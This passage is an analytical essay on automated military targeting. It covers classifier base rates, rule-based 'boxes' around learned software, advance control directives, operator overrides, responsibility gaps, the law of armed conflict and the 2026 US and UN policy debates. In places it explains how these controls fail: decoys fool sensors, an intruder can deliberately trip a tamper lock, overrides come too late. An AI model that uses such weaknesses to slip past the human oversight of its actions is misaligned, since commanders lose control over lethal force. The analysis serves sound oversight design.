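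The result can be much worse if the software's probabilities come from a different place. Suppose a classifier marks 98 per cent of military vehicles as military, but also 2 per cent of civilian ones. Engineers test it in an area where half the vehicles are military, and an army then uses it elsewhere. For every 1,000 vehicles, the results would be:

| Share of vehicles that are military | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Chance that a marked vehicle is military |
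|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 10 | 98% |
| 10% | 98 | 18 | 84% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Where one vehicle in ten is military, about 16 of every 100 attacks would hit a civilian vehicle. The classifier works as well as before and has the same evidence about each vehicle, but the mix of traffic has changed. Unless someone has corrected for this, the screen still shows 98 per cent and the system fires.

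The correction is simple:

odds after the observation = odds before × strength of the evidence

The classifier marks a military vehicle 49 times as often as a civilian one (98 ÷ 2), so the evidence has a strength of 49. If half the vehicles are military, a mark raises the odds that a vehicle is military from 1:1 to 49:1, a probability of 98 per cent. If one in ten is military, the odds rise from 1:9 to 49:9, a probability of 84 per cent. Reaching 98 per cent in that case would require evidence nine times as strong, which corresponds to a score of about 99.8 per cent in the original test area.

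Engineers can make the system account for the share of vehicles on the road that are military, but somebody has to estimate that share, and it may fall within an hour if refugees start using the road. A cautious designer would use the lowest plausible share and show it next to the probability that a vehicle is military, so that an officer who sees a line of family cars can correct the estimate.

People make mistakes too, and an officer's personal threshold isn't written down, whereas lawyers and commanders can discuss a numerical threshold before the mission and compare it with the results afterwards. But the number is the same whatever is at stake, whether the target is a truck with one driver or a bus with 50 passengers. It would be sensible to require more certainty for the bus, but deciding how much more means weighing harm against advantage, which Koch says software can't do. When there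 is time to ask an officer, it is therefore better to use the threshold to decide which targets to show them than to authorise fire. A frigate under missile attack may not have time to ask, but the risk of hitting a civilian object by mistake is lower there because few of them fly just above the water at 300 metres per second.

### A box around the classifier

Koch wants to combine several limits into a "box" around the AI. He doesn't explain in detail how this would work for software that has learned from data. In the usual design, the learned component makes a proposal, and separate software approves or blocks it using rules that engineers can inspect.

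A geographic limit is the easiest to build. Koch's example is a no-fly zone, and the software can check a weapon's expected point of impact in the same way. If jamming might shift the drone's estimated position by 300 metres, the software has to add 300 metres to the margin around the zone. The limit protects people only while they are inside the zone, so a family that drives out loses its protection.

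Designers can also set limits using a model of what is physically possible. If the classifier labels an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the software can calculate how such a missile would fly and reject the label when the aircraft is too slow or turns in the wrong way. In 2003, a model of only the missile types Iraq was known to have might have led the software to reject that label for the Tornado.

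Facts about equipment can serve the same purpose. Since an SA-22 needs about five minutes to get ready, designers could keep the software from treating a truck that stopped one minute ago as an immediate threat. But a well-trained crew might need only three minutes, and the box would then delay the response while the drone was already in danger. A box can also reject only those proposals that look impossible, so a civilian truck that has been parked for an hour would pass even if the classifier had mistaken it for an SA-22.

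Koch's tamper lock blocks all automatic use of weapons if an intruder interferes with the system's controls, until an authorised person unlocks it, for example with a special key. The lock doesn't help against cardboard wheels, because the enemy deceives the sensor without touching the controls. An intruder who only wants to disarm a ship could also trigger the lock deliberately. Designers can reduce this danger by letting the crew continue to fire manually, which is compatible with Koch's description, but manual fire may be too slow against fast missiles.

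### Orders for when nobody can intervene

Someone has to choose all these limits. Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a document for this purpose called an "advance control directive". It would govern a system when people can't usefully intervene because events move too fast, events move too slowly for anyone to stay attentive, or the radio link is down. Devitt modeled it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which medical treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

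The commander would prepare the directive in a simulator with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They would slow down a fast event, such as a cyberattack, enough to discuss each of the system's decisions, and speed up a slow one, such as a long underwater patrol. They would use the results to decide what the system may do and under which conditions, and to check that it interprets its orders correctly.

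Devitt suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country. The examples in this table are invented and involve two armed drones searching for SA-22s.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the system | Five hours of flight; the camera can't see through cloud |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, visibility of at least 5 km |
| Authorised missions | Attack SA-22s in the marked area until 14:00 |
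| Legal and other rules | Rules of engagement for this mission |
| Commander's goals and risk preferences | Lose a drone rather than attack a doubtful target |
| Lines of responsibility | Manufacturer: tested functions; commander: area, times and thresholds |
| Safety procedures | Hold fire if camera and radar disagree |
| Damaged drones | Land at one of two recovery points |
| Records | Keep images, scores and the rules applied |

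The commander who signs would need to know the system intimately. Superiors would need to understand its main decision points, and the higher commander would generally accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt also wants commanders to have all the relevant facts, just as a patient's directive carries more weight after several informed conversations with doctors. A commander's signature would carry little weight if the manufacturer had concealed that the classifier fails in fog.

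Even a careful directive could fail if conditions in the field change. Suppose people flee a nearby town at 11:00, and the share of military vehicles on the road falls from a half to a tenth. The area, time and visibility still match the directive, but the share of civilian vehicles among the drones' targets rises from 2 to about 16 per cent. A ceasefire at noon would also make the directive obsolete, and drones without a radio link would not receive the update.

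Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Many studies have found that advance care directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt replies that people can limit a machine to a few functions and that, unlike a patient, it won't change its mind. That makes its behaviour easier to plan, but it can also be a weakness. When a directive no longer fits the situation, relatives and doctors in a hospital can interpret it, but a drone out of contact has nobody to do this. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, whereas the people in the drones' search area haven't agreed to any risk.

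Designers could make the authority to attack expire early when conditions change. For example, the drones could stop attacking if visibility drops below 5 kilometres or if traffic doubles. In the example, the refugees would have triggered this safeguard, but the ceasefire would not. Making the authority valid for only a short time would limit the damage from changes the sensors can't detect, although the drones would be unavailable more often.

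### The power to say "nevertheless"

Koch's own solution also has people do much of the thinking before the mission. In his 2024 essay, they weigh consequences and virtues and express the result as system parameters. During the mission, Koch wants the operator to be able to overrule the machine with a "nevertheless" that depends on the situation.

The proposals complement each other. Devitt's directive is meant for times when nobody can intervene, so a drone could follow it after losing contact and accept Koch's overrides again once the link returns. The directive is also signed, which could make responsibility easier to trace. Koch insists that people beyond the operator take responsibility for the system's design and use, but dozens of them may set its parameters over many years, and without a common document it could be hard to find out who chose each one.

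An override may come too late, as the frigate's supervisor had only about 20 seconds to abort a shot at the slower missile. Operators who trust the machine may also not use the override at all. The FCAS panel seems to have underestimated these problems. Patriot raised significant questions when it shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, yet according to FCAS Forum's minutes from March 2023, someone cited it as a system that had worked with highly automated functions for 30 years without raising any.

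Designers could make an override more useful by having the screen count down the seconds until an abort is no longer possible. One action should stop the whole command chain, including any repeat shots, but leave the ship's other defences running. The override control should also have only one meaning, unlike Patriot's "ready" order, which an officer gave to prepare the launchers but which caused a launch.

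An operator can use a "nevertheless" either to stop an attack that the software permits or to attack despite a warning that the attack breaks a rule. Cancelling a strike on a building usually does little harm, so one button should be enough. For an attack despite a warning, the system could require a written reason and a second officer's approval. On a frigate with 11 seconds to decide, however, the delay could get the crew killed if the warning is wrong. The designers would have to allow exceptions for self-defence, and these would weaken the safeguard in the same situations where crews have shot down friendly aircraft.

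### Questions for a reviewer

Koch wants simulations, tests in isolated environments, real trials and audits by independent third parties before armed forces use such a system. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 2 per cent of the marked vehicles are civilian, testers need 149 marked vehicles without a mistake. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000. The tests have to resemble the mission, because the result depends on the traffic as well as the classifier. In the example, the civilian share of the marked vehicles rose from 2 to about 16 per cent although the classifier had not changed.

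From the test results and the logs, a reviewer should be able to answer the following questions:

- How many of the vehicles that the software marked were civilian, and what share of all vehicles in the test area was military?
- How many real targets did it miss?
- Did the testers try fog, tarpaulins and decoys, and how far did accuracy fall?
- For each attack, how old were the data, and did supposedly independent reports come from the same sensor?
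- Which rules of engagement did the software check, and which did it leave to a person?
- Who set each threshold and boundary, who last changed it, and what did that person know about the system's weaknesses?
- Did the system ever continue to attack after the conditions for its authority had ended?
- What did it do when testers cut the radio link?
- How many seconds did operators have to stop each attack, and how often did they manage it when the target was wrong?
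- How often did officers attack despite a warning, and what reasons did they give?

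## Who answers for the result, and what does the law require?

Complete logs would let a reviewer reconstruct who set each threshold and who approved each strike. They wouldn't settle who should answer for a mistake, because a command chain spreads the decisions over many people and sometimes over years. Suppose a drone destroys a bus and kills 12 civilians, and an inquiry finds that four people contributed:

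| Person | Contribution | When |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Wrote code that counted one camera's report twice | A year earlier |
| Planner | Assumed that half the vehicles on the road were military, and set no date for checking this | Three months earlier |
| Commander | Authorised attacks on the road until 14:00 and did not react to a report of refugees | Report at 11:00 |
| Operator | Approved the strike after ten seconds without enlarging the image | 11:40 |

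The software proposes an attack only if the target is at least 98 per cent likely to be military. The camera's report was nine times as likely for a military vehicle as for a civilian one. The software started from even odds and counted the report twice, which gave odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99 per cent. But only one vehicle in ten was military by then, and the report should have counted once, so the correct figure was 50 per cent. Fixing either mistake alone would have lowered the displayed figure to 90 per cent, and the software would not have proposed the attack. The commander could also have suspended the attacks, and the operator could have refused. Any one of the four could therefore have saved the passengers alone.

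### Koch's "accountable responsibility"

Koch argues in his 2022 paper that the software cannot be a fifth culprit, because responsibility requires freedom. He traces the word "responsibility" to the courtroom, where a judge calls on people to respond to questions about their own actions. People bear responsibility in research, development and certification as well as in preparing and carrying out operations, so everyone in the example bears it.

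Koch and Keisinger (2024), in *How Can Responsible AI Be Implemented?*, consider their standard of "accountable responsibility" more fundamental than any rule about who is in or on the loop. They argue that fully automated weapons on unmanned platforms may be justifiable and sometimes necessary. A rule that a person must approve every shot would forbid such weapons, so they instead require a design that guarantees a distinct "somebody" is always responsible.

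The bus example supports them on one point. The operator was in the loop, so the attack complied with the stricter rule, and an inquiry that checked only for human approval would have found nothing wrong. Under Koch's standard, the inquiry would also examine the planner and the programmer.

But the example involves four different people, and Koch gives no method for dividing responsibility among them. He also holds that people can only assume responsibility voluntarily, and that legal liability is not enough. It is hard to see how a system's design could guarantee this willingness. A design can prevent the software from starting until someone has signed for each setting, but that person might sign without willingly accepting responsibility.

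### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that nobody may be left to blame. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, pointed out that we normally hold people responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so blaming either of them would be unfair.

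Robert Sparrow made a related argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he concluded that using weapons that choose their own targets would be unethical. He believes that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, and he argued that nobody can answer for the deaths these weapons cause. The programmer may have warned the buyers that the system makes mistakes, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

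The bus is not such a case, because the double counting was an ordinary programming mistake and the commander ignored a report. There would be a gap if nobody had made a mistake. Suppose the code was correct, the traffic figure was current and the operator studied the image for two minutes. A system with a 98 per cent threshold will still occasionally propose a civilian vehicle that looks military even to a careful observer, and 12 people could then be killed although everyone did their job.

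In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US defence institute, Filler (2026) replies that any gap comes from institutions' choices, not from the technology. Filler's model is the captain of a US Navy ship, who answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. By this standard, the commander answers for the bus even if no one made a mistake.

This reply changes the meaning of "responsible". Matthias and Sparrow mean someone who deserves blame, but a captain may have to explain the accident and lose her command without deserving blame for it. An army can adopt Filler's rule and still have deaths for which nobody deserves punishment. Blameless mistakes by human crews also caused such deaths before AI existed.

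The gap in responsibility is smaller over many attacks than it looks in a single case. Nobody can predict which civilian vehicles the software will propose, but whoever sets the threshold can predict roughly how many. In 1,000 attacks on targets that are each 98 per cent likely to be military, about 20 targets can be expected to be civilian. The person who accepted that number can't plausibly claim that those 20 errors were unforeseeable.

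### Blame for the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries that the nearest human operator will be wrongly blamed when an automated system fails. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The officer who ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" before the second Patriot accident may have been in this position.

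In the bus example, the operator's approval is the last human act before the strike and the easiest to explain to the public. Yet the operator had the least time, and the figure on the screen was wrong because of two other people. Filler expects senior leaders to benefit from such situations by claiming that they knew too little or had too little control, which shifts accountability to people below them.

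*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) adds "mad" and "cooked" apples to the familiar "bad apples" in an army. Mad apples are people who are unable to be responsible for what they do, and cooked apples are good people whom the military puts in untenable positions. The chapter warns that some operators feel overly responsible for a complex system they are only part of. It suggests adding questions about responsibility to the interviews that researchers use to study critical decisions. An interviewer might ask, for example, whether refusing the strike had felt like a real option.

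The operator still bears some blame, because enlarging the image would have taken a few seconds and might have shown the passengers. A reasonable inquiry would ask what each person could have known, how long they had and whether they had the authority to stop the attack. By those tests the commander is most at fault, having had a warning, 40 minutes and full authority. If the operator hurried because 50 more proposals were waiting, whoever decided how many people would staff the post shares some of the operator's blame.

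### Does the system weaken moral judgement?

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, raised a more basic objection in a 2021 paper. She argued that AI targeting systems undermine people's capacity to act as moral agents, because operators work inside a process that turns human beings into data. If she is right, naming a responsible operator achieves little. The operator in the example looked at a box labelled "99 per cent" and may never have thought about passengers.

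Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, also criticises the promise that AI weapons will make wars more humane. She describes a panel at a 2024 AI exhibition in Washington that seemed to argue that responsible powers must acquire these weapons to deter irresponsible ones, and that, being responsible, they will use the weapons responsibly. The last step assumes the responsible use that the panel needed to demonstrate.

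Koch and Keisinger make a related argument that giving up AI would increase the risk of collateral damage, for example because armed forces would identify targets less precisely. That may be true of many attacks, but a more accurate missile would not have helped the people on the bus, because precision protects civilians only if the attacker has chosen the right target.

The evidence on moral agency is mixed. Filler cites research on drone crews who watch people for long periods in high definition. Many become closely involved with the people they watch, and some suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress about what they have done or seen, so a screen doesn't necessarily make killing feel remote. However, these crews watch for much longer than ten seconds, so we may learn little from them about an operator who works through a list. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were more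 reluctant to approve strikes when the information came from AI, which counts somewhat against Schwarz.

Filler shares part of her concern. Following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, he treats moral judgement as a skill that people lose without practice. But he adds that a commander is not blameless either if they knowingly choose a more predictable human process over a less proven but more precise and tightly constrained AI system, and this leads to avoidable harm.

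### Traceability is not accountability

Engineers often respond to these concerns with better logs. Filler objects that this confuses traceability with accountability. Traceability is a technical property, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a particular output, whereas accountability is a moral and legal condition in which a human being has to answer for the consequences.

In the bus case, a good log would show the duplicated report, the outdated traffic figure, the 11:00 message and the approval at 11:40. An army that kept this log but never opened an inquiry would have traceability without accountability. If it instead dismissed the commander without reading the log, nobody would find the programming mistake, and it would still be there for the next commander.

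Logs may even add to the unfairness that Elish describes. They record an operator's click to the millisecond, but the planner may have chosen the traffic figure in a meeting that nobody recorded. Tracing the planner's part requires a record of who chose each setting, when and why.

Filler's own division of responsibility is more specific than Koch's:

- Developers answer for design limitations and biases that they could foresee.
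- Operators answer for judging the situation and using the system properly.
- Commanders keep ultimate responsibility for authorising its use.
- States answer for the laws and institutions that govern it.

In the bus case, the programmer would answer for the double counting, the operator for the unopened image and the commander for not suspending the attacks. This list omits the planner. Filler's principle that responsibility follows authority would probably make whoever had the power to approve the traffic figure responsible for it, perhaps the commander's predecessor. Devitt adds that commanders must take responsibility for inaction as well as action, which covers the 40 minutes after the report.

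### Meaningful human control as a standard

Many governments and campaigners prefer the standard of meaningful human control. *Meaningful human control of autonomous systems* explains that this standard concerns the degree, quality and intentionality of control, so pressing "approve" without understanding the proposal would not be enough. In the interview with Ethics and Armed Forces, Koch complained that the phrase can be interpreted as flexibly as any legal term. Rieks was more favorable because he thinks it offers a responsible middle way between a ban and unlimited use.

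The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly in 2018, with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. "Tracing" requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

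The strike on the bus fails the tracking condition because the software did not respond to the refugees' arrival, which gave the commander's side a strong reason to stop. Whether the strike meets the tracing condition depends on whether anyone in charge understood that the 98 per cent threshold relied on a traffic figure from three months earlier. Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so a frigate's automatic defence could meet both. An approval button does not guarantee that a system meets either.

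*Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages* objects that the standard assumes operators decide autonomously. Drawing on feminist studies of technology, the article argues that autonomy belongs to combinations of people and machines, not to either alone. This contradicts Koch, who reserves autonomy for persons. The article's view describes the operator's situation well, but a court can't question a combination, so it still has to decide which people to call.

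### The duties in the law of armed conflict

The main duties apply to people and states, whatever technology they use. Most are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Germany is a party to it, while the United States is not but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

| Duty | What it requires | Who performs it, and when, if people convert the decision in advance |
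|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives; in case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Engineers and planners, months before, by choosing the classifier and threshold; the operator, seconds before, if approval remains |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | The commander, when authorising a whole group of attacks |
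| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce harm; cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Planners and the commander beforehand; then anyone who can still stop the attack |
| Weapon review | Determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare | Government lawyers and testers, before use |
| Command responsibility | Prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about | The commander and superiors, before and after the attack |

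None of these rules requires a person to approve each shot. The protocol's rule on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which fits people who set conditions hours earlier. But it is hard to say what counts as one attack. If the commander's authorisation until 14:00 is a single attack, one proportionality judgement in the morning might be enough, but if each strike is a separate attack, somebody has to make or confirm that judgement each time. The longer an authorisation lasts and the more targets it covers, the weaker the case for treating it as one attack.

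Suppose the commander decided at 08:00 that strikes on an empty road would hardly endanger bystanders. By 11:00 families are walking along it, and the same strike on a real military truck might kill five of them. The 08:00 judgement no longer holds, and the duty to suspend an attack applies. If the decision has been converted into automatic commands, someone has to learn of the change and be able to act on it, or the software has to stop by itself when the traffic changes. Otherwise nobody is carrying out that duty at 11:40, even if everyone met their duties at 08:00.

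Weapon reviews also become harder when software changes often. A lawyer who reviewed the bus-striking system in January would have examined a classifier, a traffic figure and an approval screen, and an update might have changed all three by June. Hegseth's demand that forces be able to use new models within 30 days of release leaves little time to repeat the review. Filler argues that commanders must be able to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, so they may not lawfully use a system that nobody can reliably understand in the given situation. On that reading, updates can make a lawful system unlawful until someone tests it again.

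Command responsibility is hard to apply to converted decisions because it covers crimes by subordinates, and software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The programmer may work for a company outside the chain of command. An honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime, because the main offences require intent or knowledge. The inquiry into the bus might therefore end without a criminal conviction, although the commander could face military discipline. Even if no individual is guilty, the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation.

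### Did a German court ban algorithms?

Koch finds support for his view of human responsibility in a German case about hijacked aircraft. The Aviation Security Act of January 2005 allowed the German armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Germany's constitutional court declared this provision void a year later. In the 2024 interview, Koch said that legislators had wanted to spare the pilot the responsibility by providing a set of rules, and that the court, if he understood it correctly, was expressing "a ban on algorithmization".

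The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* does not go that far. It rests on two grounds, also identified in the law journal note *Aerial Security Law*. First, the federal parliament had no power to pass the provision, because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this kind of emergency. Second, the provision violated the right to life and human dignity of innocent people on board, since the state may not treat a person as a mere object.

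Two details count against Koch's interpretation. The act left the decision to human judgement rather than a formula, since only the defence minister or a deputising member of the government could order the shot, after judging that nothing else would avert the danger. And the court had no substantive objection to shooting down an aircraft that was unmanned or carried only the attackers. The conditions for firing would have been the same in those cases, so the problem was whom the state would kill, not the existence of written rules for killing.

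Koch's reading still has some merit. The court refused to let a law permit in advance the killing of innocent passengers, but left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. This leaves room for a personal decision outside the rules, much like Koch's "nevertheless".

The judgment still has little bearing on weapons in war, because it concerned passengers in a peacetime emergency, and the law of armed conflict allows some foreseen civilian deaths. The anti-ship missiles in Koch's frigate example carry nobody, and the court did not object to shooting down targets with nobody aboard.

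### The American rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not clearly define "appropriate". Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a flowchart for approvals and a working group, but no major new limits. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the revised directive still requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

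The directive also uses intent to define failure. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the 2012 edition called an engagement "unintended" if it damaged people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. This included collateral damage beyond what the commander's intent allowed. The operator intended to hit the vehicle on the road but not a bus full of civilians, so an investigator would have to decide which description of the target counts.

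On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the policy within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the reviews should help the policy keep pace with AI. The order also aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Gallego's office. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to be public yet.

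Congress may write some of the policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. The draft broadly supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also contains several requirements:

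- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation.
- The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must test it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt.
- A central database must collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- No AI may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The database could have helped in the bus example. If another unit had noticed and reported the double counting before anyone died, the programmer could have fixed it. The testing requirement may be harder to meet, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for it by two-thirds.

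These provisions came from a committee. To become law, they still had to pass the full Senate, survive negotiations with the House of Representatives and receive the president's signature. The Arms Control Association also reports that the Pentagon decided in January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The provisions matter more as a result, because a supplier's contract can no longer rule out a use that the law allows.

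### The UN conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that most governments at the review conference in Geneva wanted a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

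*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week. On the last night, "protocol" became "instrument", and at around 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, "negotiate" became "elaborate". A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 before states decide whether it should be binding.

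Supporters of a treaty argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions. The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia says that existing law covers these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

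Russia is right that the existing duties apply to automated weapons, but those duties leave important questions open, such as how long one authorisation may last, how many targets it may cover and who has to watch for changes. A protocol could answer these with fixed limits, such as making an authorisation to attack vehicles on a public road expire after an hour. States could adopt the same limit sooner as a voluntary norm, but they could also drop it when it became inconvenient.

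Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, called it an "empty agreement". Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this in 1997 with a treaty on anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined it, but the United States and Russia did not.

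### Does software that waits for approval count?

Many volitive engines would prepare and route commands but leave the approval of each strike to a person. The rules treat them quite differently:

| Rules | Do they cover such software? |
|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, through the people and states that use it |
| Weapon reviews | Probably, if the software shapes how forces attack, but practice differs between states |
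| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, if the software is part of a weapon system; probably not if it is a separate planning tool |
| Senate committee's draft | Possibly, because it covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons |
| UN talks | Mostly not, because the usual definition requires selecting and engaging targets without human intervention |

DoD's directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The software may still find possible targets, point them out, rank the selected ones and time the shot. Such weapons must meet the directive's general requirements, but they need special approval from senior officials only if they also have an autonomous mode. A supplier who adds a "fire unless vetoed" setting would therefore normally need that approval, even if the army promises never to use the setting. The directive exempts some supervised systems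 that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massive attacks, so the frigate's automatic mode would probably not need the approval.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that people confuse semi-autonomous weapons with supervised autonomous ones. In the bus example, the system was semi-autonomous because the operator approved the target. If it had fired after ten seconds without an objection, it would have been a supervised autonomous weapon. Tan wants to update the existing definitions rather than replace them.

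CSIS proposes a larger change, treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, including the software that connects sensors, commanders and launchers. This would bring programs such as Maven much more clearly under the directive. Under the present definitions, the Pentagon can classify a program that only passes on approved orders as a planning tool, even though an error in the program can send a missile to the wrong coordinates.

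A wider definition would not by itself require closer supervision. Under the directive, an operator who approves a target has selected it, even if the software had already discarded most of the other possible targets, so the whole system could count as semi-autonomous.
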